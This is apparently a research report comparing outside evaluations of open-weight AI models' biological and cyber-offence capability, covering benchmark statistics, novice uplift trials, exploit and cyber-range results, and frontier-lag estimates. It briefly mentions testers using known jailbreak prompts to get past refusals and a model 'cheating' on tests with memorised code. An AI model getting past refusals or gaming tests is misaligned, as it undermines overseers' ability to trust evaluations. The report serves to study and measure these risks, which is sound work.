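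The keyword counts have a similar problem, because they can change even when the model's knowledge doesn't. When CAISI added publicly known prompts meant to get past refusals, GLM-5.2's answers often contained fewer relevant keywords, although the prompts didn't change what the model knew.

### Why a saturated test cannot rank models

By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered most public multiple-choice biology tests saturated. WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, while VCT still left room for models to improve on the best scores.

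When a test is saturated, the gaps between models' scores shrink. Suppose one model has twice another's odds of answering each question correctly. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one will score about 67%, but if the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one will score only about 97.4%. On a 100-question test, the first gap is 17 points and the standard error of each score is about 5 points. The second gap, 2.4 points, is about one standard error, so the weaker model could easily come out ahead by luck.

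Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%. A score above that may just mean that the model makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the test.

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so its standard error is only about one percentage point for a model that scores 85%. It can therefore still detect small differences between models, but those differences seem to be weak evidence of practical ability. DeepSeek V3 scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on WMDP-Bio, so an outsider with only those scores would have considered the two models about equal, yet Claude got almost four times as many BioLP-Bench cases right.

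One remedy is to make the same questions harder. OpenAI runs ProtocolQA without the answer options, which lowers the expert baseline to 54%. GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8% on this version. The older DeepSeek R1 scored 76.9% with the options, but the two results aren't comparable, even though both are called ProtocolQA scores.

### Why Ho and Berg prefer VCT

Ho and Berg think VCT is much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, partly because it is harder, but also because its questions cover practical problems that come up in work with animal viruses and often require tacit knowledge. ProtocolQA questions, by contrast, test whether a model can spot an error inserted into a public protocol. A person with bad intentions could download the correct version, so it isn't obvious how a model that spots the error would help them.

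This argument seems right, and the Shanghai results support the part about WMDP, but it doesn't establish how informative VCT scores are about harm. Ho and Berg are generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice tests, though they think models beating experts on VCT makes it more credible that models could help amateurs.

They also conclude that a poor benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, while a good score is ambiguous. For undocumented models, the first conclusion holds only if the tester gave the model a fair chance. Mistral Small's 14.7% on BioLP-Bench is reassuring, but it would be more so if the laboratory had tried several prompts and given the model tools.

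### Does a high score mean that people could do more in a laboratory?

A benchmark tests a model alone, but a person using the model has to ask the right questions, notice its mistakes and carry out the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured the part of this that happens at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, but they did worse than the models did alone, so they did not make full use of the models' ability.

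In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone, then gave them tasks in a real laboratory that modelled a workflow in viral genetics. In the language model group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group.

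The trial had too few successes to show much about whether language models help or hinder people in completing the full sequence. The difference of 1.4 points has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Even if language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, the trial would probably not have detected it, because the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors at those rates.

The individual tasks gave more data. The researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have more than doubled the likelihood of success, or lowered it by about a quarter. This analysis was also post hoc (not planned before the trial), so another study needs to confirm the result.

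The trial is still the best evidence against using benchmark scores to measure what novices can do. By mid-2025, the best models had beaten experts on VCT and BioLP-Bench. If those scores had translated directly into laboratory skill, many more people in the group with language models should have finished. Some participants lost time to incorrect answers from the models, and many lacked the basic skills to follow correct ones.

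### How far the trial applies to today's models

One objection to the trial is that its models are out of date. CAISI ranks GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, about level with GPT-5.2, which is months newer than the models the novices used. Some downloadable models are therefore probably more capable than those in the trial. Novices wouldn't necessarily do much better with them, because they would still need steady hands and basic technique, but a newer model might make fewer of the mistakes that held people back.

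Another objection is that novices may be the wrong people to study, because someone with laboratory training can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes the company's test of its own model, in which PhD-level biologists planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to a model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although even the best plans were not fully viable. This suggests that trained people can get substantial help from a recent model, at least with planning.

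Ho and Berg add that a laboratory trial may overstate uplift, because the organisers supply a working laboratory that an attacker would have to find or build. It may also understate uplift, because participants stop when the study ends, while a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer. Ho and Berg also think the claim that hands-on skill is the real bottleneck is somewhat overstated. Virologists regard this skill as important, but not clearly more important than the other obstacles.

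Laboratory studies are rare, and more would help. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) had novices produce a harmless protein in bacteria with or without a language model. They saw some sign of benefit, but the study had only ten participants and the result wasn't statistically significant. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with novices and 2026 models. The nearest equivalent for the undocumented models is Reflection's small study of novices using Kimi K3 or Beam.

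## What have independent cyber tests found?

Cyber capability is easier to test than biological capability because testers can have a model carry out all or part of an attack on test computers. In biology, they have to infer from quiz answers what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Outside testers have also published more cyber results than biology results on undocumented models. The most complete results are for GLM-5.2, which several of them tested within weeks of its release.

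### From puzzles to simulated networks

The narrowest tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) problems, which come from hacking competitions. The organiser hides a string of text, the "flag", in something like a flawed program or an encrypted file, and whoever recovers it has solved the problem, so grading is automatic. Cybench, a well-known set, has 40 problems from professional competitions, according to TakeOverBench. The harder problems in CAISI's CTF-Archive come from a platform that Arizona State University developed.

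SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on 34 of the Cybench problems, and the model solved 29 of them, or 85%. It solved only 39% of CTF-Archive. Since results on two sets of CTF problems can differ this much, a CTF score means little unless the reader knows which problems the tester used.

CyberGym uses real flaws in open-source software. The model gets the program's code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it, usually crashing the program. Discovering a flaw is a different skill, and an attack requires much more than a crash. An analysis by noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, notes that CyberGym's creators collected 759 crashes, checked them by hand, and confirmed nine zero-days, which are flaws the developers didn't know about.

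A CyberGym score may also reflect the software around a model more than the model itself. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 1,278 of 1,507 tasks (84.8%) on the first attempt when run inside the company's security system, which divides the work among specialised agents. The older GLM-5.1 had scored 84.0% in the same system. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the benchmark hardly distinguished the two models when they ran in this system.

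Building an exploit means turning a flaw into control over the target. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, describe this as a series of steps and object to benchmarks that count a crash as success, because the hard steps come after the crash. Their benchmark tests models on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can.

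Sixteen markers record how far the model gets. The first ones show that it reached the faulty code and caused a crash. Later ones show that it could read and write memory freely, and the last shows that it could run code of its own choosing (arbitrary code execution). Epoch AI says V8's standard defences stay on throughout. Another benchmark, *ExploitGym*, includes tasks on V8 and the Linux kernel, and runs each task with and without such defences.

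The broadest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In "The Last Ones", a range that AISI uses, the attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has a similar purpose. Its scenarios draw on real incidents, and the model must choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when something fails.

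### Four assessments of GLM-5.2

| Tester | Tests | Results for GLM-5.2 | Where the tester placed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, plus older benchmarks in its statistical model | 21.4% and 39.3% | Near Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | 70 short tasks | Similar to the closest closed models at all four difficulty levels | Near Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
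| AISI, ranges | The Last Ones and others | About step 11 of 32 on The Last Ones | Near Claude Opus 4.5 |
| SaferAI | Cybench and CyberGym | 29 of 34 on Cybench | 2 to 4 months behind GPT-5.5 |
| Irregular | Atomic Tasks, CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber | Solved three demanding Atomic Tasks, none of the scenarios or research challenges | In the range of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable |

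CAISI and AISI used different tasks, and both found that Opus 4.6 was the closest match to GLM-5.2 on the narrower skills, which is good evidence of GLM-5.2's rank. AISI's closest matches stayed the same when it used all 96 of its short tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The match at every difficulty level is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, too few to detect any but a large difference.

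SaferAI's Cybench result clearly shows that GLM-5.2 can solve most professional CTF problems of this kind, but it is less useful for ranking GLM-5.2 against other models. The standard error is about 6 points and the score is close to the maximum, so the test is unlikely to reliably separate GLM-5.2 from a somewhat better model.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports the biggest contrast between results on individual tasks and on full attack scenarios. It describes strong performance by GLM-5.2 on Atomic Tasks, which are self-contained technical problems. The three that the model solved required several stages of exploitation, low-level debugging and a change of approach after a first attempt failed. On CyScenarioBench, the model often scouted the network or completed an early stage of the attack, but it never finished a scenario. GPT-5.2, Opus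 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on that suite.

FrontierCyber, Irregular's third suite, gives a model the open-ended goal of finding vulnerabilities in real targets. GLM-5.2 read source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour, but again solved nothing. Irregular considers this partial progress relevant to real research. The progress is hard to use for ranking models, because two models can both score zero even if one got much further than the other.

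CAISI's method would have trouble representing such an uneven model. It gives each model a single number for cyber ability, as though being better at one kind of task meant being better at all of them. CAISI chose this approach for its simplicity and because it predicts results well. Its own scores show what gets lost, however. On its scale, where 400 points multiply a model's odds of success by ten, the gap between models A and B on one benchmark is roughly

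gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds of A / odds of B), where odds = score / (1 − score).

| Distance from GLM-5.2 up to | On CTF-Archive | On ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 227 points | 161 points |
| Mythos Preview | 188 points | 276 points |

These conversions are approximate, partly because an ExploitBench score is a share of markers, not a success rate. But they show GLM-5.2 closer to Mythos Preview than to GPT-5.5 at puzzles, and closer to GPT-5.5 at building exploits. How far GLM-5.2 is behind "the frontier" therefore depends on which leading model and which benchmark one chooses.

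### How to calculate a lag

The basic calculation of the lag subtracts one release date from another. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If it matches Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, the lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months. If it matches Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, the lag is 204 days, or 6.7 months. AISI therefore reports that GLM-5.2 trails the frontier by 4 to 7 months.

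Frontier models are released at intervals, so a lag calculated this way jumps when the comparison model changes. Suppose GLM-5.2 had scored two points below Opus 4.6. A tester who accepted a near match would report a lag of four months, while a tester who required a full match might use Opus 4.5 instead and report almost seven. The 73-day difference comes entirely from Anthropic's release schedule.

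A tester can avoid the jumps by drawing a trend line through the frontier models' ability scores. If the frontier gains *r* points a month and the undocumented model is *d* points below the line on its release date, then

lag = *d* / *r*.

A lag measured in months can shrink even when the gap in capability stays the same. If the frontier gains 50 points a month, a model 200 points below it is four months behind. If the frontier speeds up to 100 points a month, the same 200-point gap is a lag of only two months.

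This matters for one of AISI's main findings, that the cyber lag of open-weight models shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. A shorter lag gives defenders less time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download. It doesn't establish that open-weight models are getting closer to closed ones in ability, since the frontier was also moving quickly. The finding also rests on only two recent models.

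The same distinction explains how GLM-5.2 could be about four months behind and still far below the best model at the time. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), ten weeks before GLM-5.2's release. In CAISI's ExploitBench tests, Mythos Preview scored well over twice as high as GLM-5.2. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

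SaferAI's figure of two to four months seems lower than the others, but it may be measured from GPT-5.5's release in April rather than GLM-5.2's release roughly two months later. If SaferAI meant that GLM-5.2 performed like a frontier model from two to four months before GPT-5.5, then GLM-5.2 was about four to six months behind when it was released, in line with CAISI and AISI. Irregular's comparison with GPT-5.2 (December) and Opus 4.6 (February) gives about the same range.

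For GLM-5.2, I would trust the estimate "about four months on self-contained tasks, and longer on whole attacks" more than any single figure.

### Why ranges are weaker evidence

AISI gives its ranges less weight than its narrow tasks when it estimates the lag, because it has only a few ranges. It ran each model ten times on one of them, The Last Ones, which gives a fair estimate of how a model does on that network. More runs would improve that estimate but wouldn't show much about how the model would do on a different network. AISI did find broadly similar results on its other ranges, which is some evidence that the results apply beyond that network.

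The 32 steps aren't 32 separate tests either, because a model that can't get past step 12 never reaches step 13, even if it could have completed that step easily. Small differences in reliability also build up over a long attack. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *q* and can't retry, its chance of completing the whole range is *q*³², which is 52% when *q* is 98% and 19% when *q* is 95%. Real models can retry, so the effect is smaller, but two models with nearly the same skill can still get very different results.

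When a model stalls, the tester also has to work out why. AISI states that the model might lack the cyber skill for the next step, or might be unable to keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2's results on The Last Ones fit either explanation. It reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 before it stalled.

Irregular favours the second explanation. It judged GLM-5.2's techniques on bounded tasks comparable to those of the closed models, and concluded that the main gap was in carrying out long chains of dependent steps. That gap would be easier to make up for than a lack of technical skill. If Irregular is right, a better scaffold, or a person who kept track of the attack and told the model what to do next, might get GLM-5.2 considerably further than its range results suggest.

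Cyber ranges can also overstate what a model could do to a real company. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the target exists. Because every model benefits from these simplifications, they affect estimates of absolute capability more than the ranking of models. They could still change the ranking if some models set off more alarms than others.

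Despite these faults, a range comes closer than the other tests to showing whether a model could run an attack without an expert. A CTF score is better evidence of whether a model could help an expert with one difficult part of an attack.

### DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. It did much worse on The Last Ones, a cyber range where it performed below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't at the frontier of cyber capability even then, so V4-Pro must lag the frontier by more than seven months on this range. That is longer than AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months.

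CAISI estimated that V4-Pro's overall capability was about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). As with GLM-5.2, the overall figure would understate the model's skill on narrow cyber tasks, where AISI found a lag of five months.

V4-Pro's low price complicates the comparison. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro at advertised prices. For the same money, someone could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for every attempt with Opus 4.5. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

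1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 tries. Most testers give models equal token budgets, which hides the advantage of extra attempts. But extra attempts don't help with a task the model can't do, and AISI's cost figures come from tasks that were easy for both models.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published their results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model above GLM-5.2 but well below the strongest American models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.2 reported 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points between separate ExploitBench runs is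 weak evidence of a difference in capability.

The models differ more clearly in the detailed results than in the overall scores. Kimi K3 made progress up the ladder that Lee and Brumley describe, but under these test conditions it didn't reach the top step, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws. The most cyber-capable models reached it on 20 of them on average.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten runs, and the other nine averaged about step 15. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The best two publicly released closed models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten runs.

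Even a single success shows that a model can do a task. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. They are more cautious about how it ranks against other models, because Moonshot's hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. The statistical estimate of its overall cyber ability uses only ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than for the other models.

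In August, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete a whole scenario in Irregular's tests, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. In the GLM-5.3 model card, Z.ai says that both models use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. According to Axios, the post-training included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

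In its assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, as The Straits Times reports. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implied about the same lag, but the leading systems had improved a lot in the meantime, so GLM-5.3 had to be much more capable than GLM-5.2 to stay that close.

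Anthropic's results point to a similar lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 (14%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the difference of about 1.5 percentage points would have a standard error of 2.3 points, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better.

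The true uncertainty is larger because the 410 attempts cover only 41 flaws, presumably with ten attempts at each, and repeated attempts at one flaw tend to have similar outcomes. Anthropic also used a stricter measure than CAISI, counting only complete exploits, while CAISI gave credit for every marker a model reached. This is largely why Mythos Preview scored 14% on Anthropic's measure and 57% on CAISI's. The two models nearly tied on complete exploits, but they might not be as close on CAISI's measure.

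If Mythos Preview is the right match for GLM-5.3, the lag depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 129 days later, on 14 August. Z.ai released the weights two weeks after that, so the lag until anyone could download the model was about 143 days. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so a comparison that counted only publicly available closed models would start later and give a shorter lag.

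Anthropic's second test measured how often a model took full control of a program's execution, using 100 randomly chosen tasks from its private Binary Exploitation benchmark. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. These are too few successes to show whether Mythos Preview is better than GLM-5.3. Even GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 could be luck, because if each of the four successes were equally likely to come from either model, all four would come from GLM-5.3 about one time in 16.

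Other evidence makes it unlikely that the improvement over GLM-5.2 was luck. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai claims a similar increase.

The contrast with Kimi K3 is also very unlikely to be due to chance. If Kimi K3 had succeeded at GLM-5.3's average rate of 12%, it would have had at most about a 0.5% probability of getting no complete exploits on 41 flaws. But different organisations ran the two tests, so some of the gap may come from differences in their scaffolds and budgets.

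| Model | Building exploits | Simulated networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | None found | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 24% of ExploitBench markers | Step 11 of 32 on The Last Ones; no CyScenarioBench solves |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 32% of ExploitBench markers; no arbitrary code execution | Step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, with one complete attack in ten runs; one Irregular scenario |
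| GLM-5.3 (August) | Complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts | Three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios |

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on the long attacks that GLM-5.2 had failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 moved from a foothold in an application to internal services, found alternative connections through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own tools as it went. The "cheating" in the title refers to separate tests in which the model used code it had memorised.

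Irregular counted a scenario as complete if the model finished it at least once. That shows whether GLM-5.3 can complete a scenario but not how often it would. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so this kind of count depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

The leading closed models were still well ahead. Realtid reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve, although Irregular didn't give all three models identical tests. Irregular had first seen progress like GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is at least as good at these scenarios as GPT-5.2 was, its lag on them is at most about eight months. The lag could therefore be longer than the four months CAISI estimated, as GLM-5.2's was on AISI's ranges.

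Anthropic also had security researchers work with the models, which the automated benchmarks don't allow. Kumari reports that in one session, GLM-5.3 found several vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from two publicly known flaws. The exploit took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

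These sessions are good evidence of what the models can contribute to an expert's work. They don't measure uplift, because nobody tested how far the same researchers would have got without the model or with an older one, and they don't show what a beginner could achieve. They do show that judging GLM-5.3 by the 12% success rate on ExploitBench alone could underestimate it, because a skilled attacker can choose the target, discard failed attempts and step in when the model gets stuck.

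## Do general reasoning scores predict biology and cyber capability?

Grok 4.6, Mistral Large 4 and other models with few or no published outside hazard tests have to be assessed starting from their general capability scores. In biology and cyber, as in most other subjects, these scores distinguish weak models from strong ones well, but they are much worse at distinguishing models of similar strength, which is usually what an outsider wants to do.

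### The correlation that Ren and colleagues found

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They worried that a developer could raise a model's "safety" scores just by making it more capable, then advertise the higher scores as safety progress. To answer the question, they needed a single number for each model's general ability.

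They started with a table *B* that had a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most from model to model. If *wⱼ* is the weight on benchmark *j*, the capability score of model *i* is

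cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ.

This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Among the models the paper lists, scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the correlation is

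ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

More capable models generally knew more about hazardous biology and hacking, as measured by WMDP, the quiz on weapons-related knowledge. Ren and colleagues reported correlations of −0.875 in biology and −0.860 in cyber. These are negative because they scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and counted a correct WMDP answer as a sign of danger. Without that reversal, the correlations are +0.875 and +0.860.

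These correlations are very high. By comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and the science test GPQA correlated with the capability score at 0.777. WMDP therefore tracked general ability more closely than GPQA did.

The result is now mostly of historical interest because it covers models from 2024 and earlier. WMDP also resembles some of the benchmarks used in the capability score, such as MMLU, another multiple-choice knowledge test. Training compute correlated with WMDP biology scores even more strongly than the capability score did, at 0.911 after reversing the sign. The result may largely reflect bigger models remembering more facts, and it doesn't show that general scores predict skill at troubleshooting an experiment or building an exploit.

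### Is there a more recent correlation?

Epoch AI has compared the model rankings from about 15 newer benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. So a model's mathematics score is fairly informative about its coding score.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its median correlation with the individual benchmarks was 0.90, although some of that agreement is automatic because the index is calculated from them. The analysis doesn't include a correlation for VCT or any dedicated cyber benchmark, and nobody else seems to have published one for 2025 or 2026 models.

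A small calculation is possible using Z.ai's card for *GLM-5.3*. It gives scores for eight recent models on CyberGym and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions that the models answered with the help of tools. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 10) / (8 × 63) = 0.88.

This is as high as the WMDP result, and it comes from much harder tests and stronger models. But the sample is tiny, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Z.ai also chose which models and benchmarks to include and ran some of the tests itself.

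For biology, the evidence is mostly about trends over time. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of VCT more than quadrupled, and general scores also rose a great deal. In cyber, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's trend is consistent with METR's. Two abilities that both improve over time will correlate across several years of models, but that doesn't mean one can be used to rank two models released in the same month.

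There is still good reason to expect some connection. The Shanghai AI Laboratory points out that a cyberattack requires reasoning, coding and tool use as well as specialised security knowledge. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* acknowledges the argument that coding tests help a lot in evaluating cyber capability, but its own list includes only capabilities unique to cybersecurity.

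### One ability for every task

CAISI's item response model also gives each model a single ability, but it works with individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. Rearranging its formula, p = σ(θ − δ), gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ.

If models A and B attempt the same task, subtracting one model's equation from the other's cancels the task's difficulty. The ratio of their odds of success is therefore e^(θ_A − θ_B), whether the task is easy or hard. On CAISI's scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds, so a lead of *D* points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

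A 200-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of success by √10, or about 3.16. Suppose the weaker model solves a task 25% of the time. Its odds are 0.333, so the stronger model's odds are 1.054, which means the stronger model solves the task about 51% of the time. The same lead adds fewer percentage points on very easy or very hard tasks. If the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 97% of the time, and if the weaker one succeeds 2% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 6% of the time.

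This approach lets CAISI combine easy and hard benchmarks and compare models that weren't all given the same tests. However, it implies that if Mythos Preview has three times GLM-5.2's odds of answering a chemistry question correctly, it also has three times the odds of succeeding at a browser exploit.

CAISI fits a separate statistical model to cyber results but doesn't say why. This is probably because a single fit would average an AI model's hacking skill with its skill in chemistry and mathematics. Based on the lags given earlier, an estimate of narrow cyber skill from CAISI's overall results would have placed GLM-5.2 about two months too far behind the frontier and DeepSeek V4-Pro about three.

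Errors of two or three months seem fairly small, but CAISI's overall score doesn't measure only general ability. Four of its 15 benchmarks appear from their descriptions to be cyber tests (ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, Cybench and CVE-Bench). The Shanghai AI Laboratory's composite score gives even more weight to tests for a particular domain. Where it has them, they count for half the score and general benchmarks for the other half. Anyone using a composite score as a proxy should check which tests it includes, because a score that includes cyber tests can't be calculated for a model that nobody has tested on cyber.

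### Models that tie on science but not on exploits

CAISI's results for July 2026 show that a single science score can be a poor predictor of cyber skill. The table gives percentages with standard errors. PortBench is an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | PortBench | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
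| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

On GPQA, GLM-5.2 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8 and 1.5 points lower than Mythos Preview. If the errors are independent, each difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so GPQA gives almost no evidence about which model is better. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 17 points higher than GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored 36 points higher. Separate runs of ExploitBench can differ by a few points, which is far too little to explain these gaps.

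Overlapping error bars don't establish that models are equal, so perhaps GPQA is simply too noisy to reveal the true gap. To check, one can convert both results to CAISI's scale. The standard error of a model's log-odds is roughly

SE(p) / (p(1 − p)),

and multiplying by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, turns it into points. Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 on GPQA is then about 36 points, with a standard error of about 65. Its lead of about 276 points on ExploitBench is nearly four standard errors higher than that. The conversion is rough, but noise in GPQA can't plausibly account for the whole difference. Mythos Preview seems to have an advantage at building exploits that a science quiz doesn't measure.

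PortBench looks like a better proxy, since it ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and CAISI's table has seven non-cyber benchmarks, so a match by luck wouldn't be very surprising. But a plausible reason for the match is that both tests require a model to understand unfamiliar code and keep working on it with tools, which GPQA doesn't.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's results for DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are a similar example in biology. The models' general scores, like their WMDP-Bio scores, would not have predicted Claude's large lead on BioLP-Bench. DeepSeek scored 69.7% on GPQA to Claude's 72.2%, and 83.3% to Claude's 82.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test.

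Here too, a test of longer work with tools matched the hazard test better. On GAIA, a set of practical tasks such as web research and handling files, Claude scored 52.7% and DeepSeek V3 20.0%. The six models in the biology table earlier in this report rank almost the same on GAIA as on BioLP-Bench, with only DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Small changing places. The laboratory ran about a dozen general benchmarks, so one of them was quite likely to match this well by chance. Testing newer models would help show whether agentic scores are the better proxies.

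None of this justifies using a model's cyber results to estimate its biological capability. AISI says that its post on open-weight models covers only cyber capability and that readers can't draw inferences about other capabilities from it.

### Why a good predictor can stop working

The first problem with GPQA is saturation. All five models in CAISI's table scored between 90% and 96%. The mathematics tests are even closer to their limits. On one of them, SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, although Mythos Preview was far ahead on the harder software tests. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a score that was a useful proxy in 2024 may be nearly useless for 2026 models.

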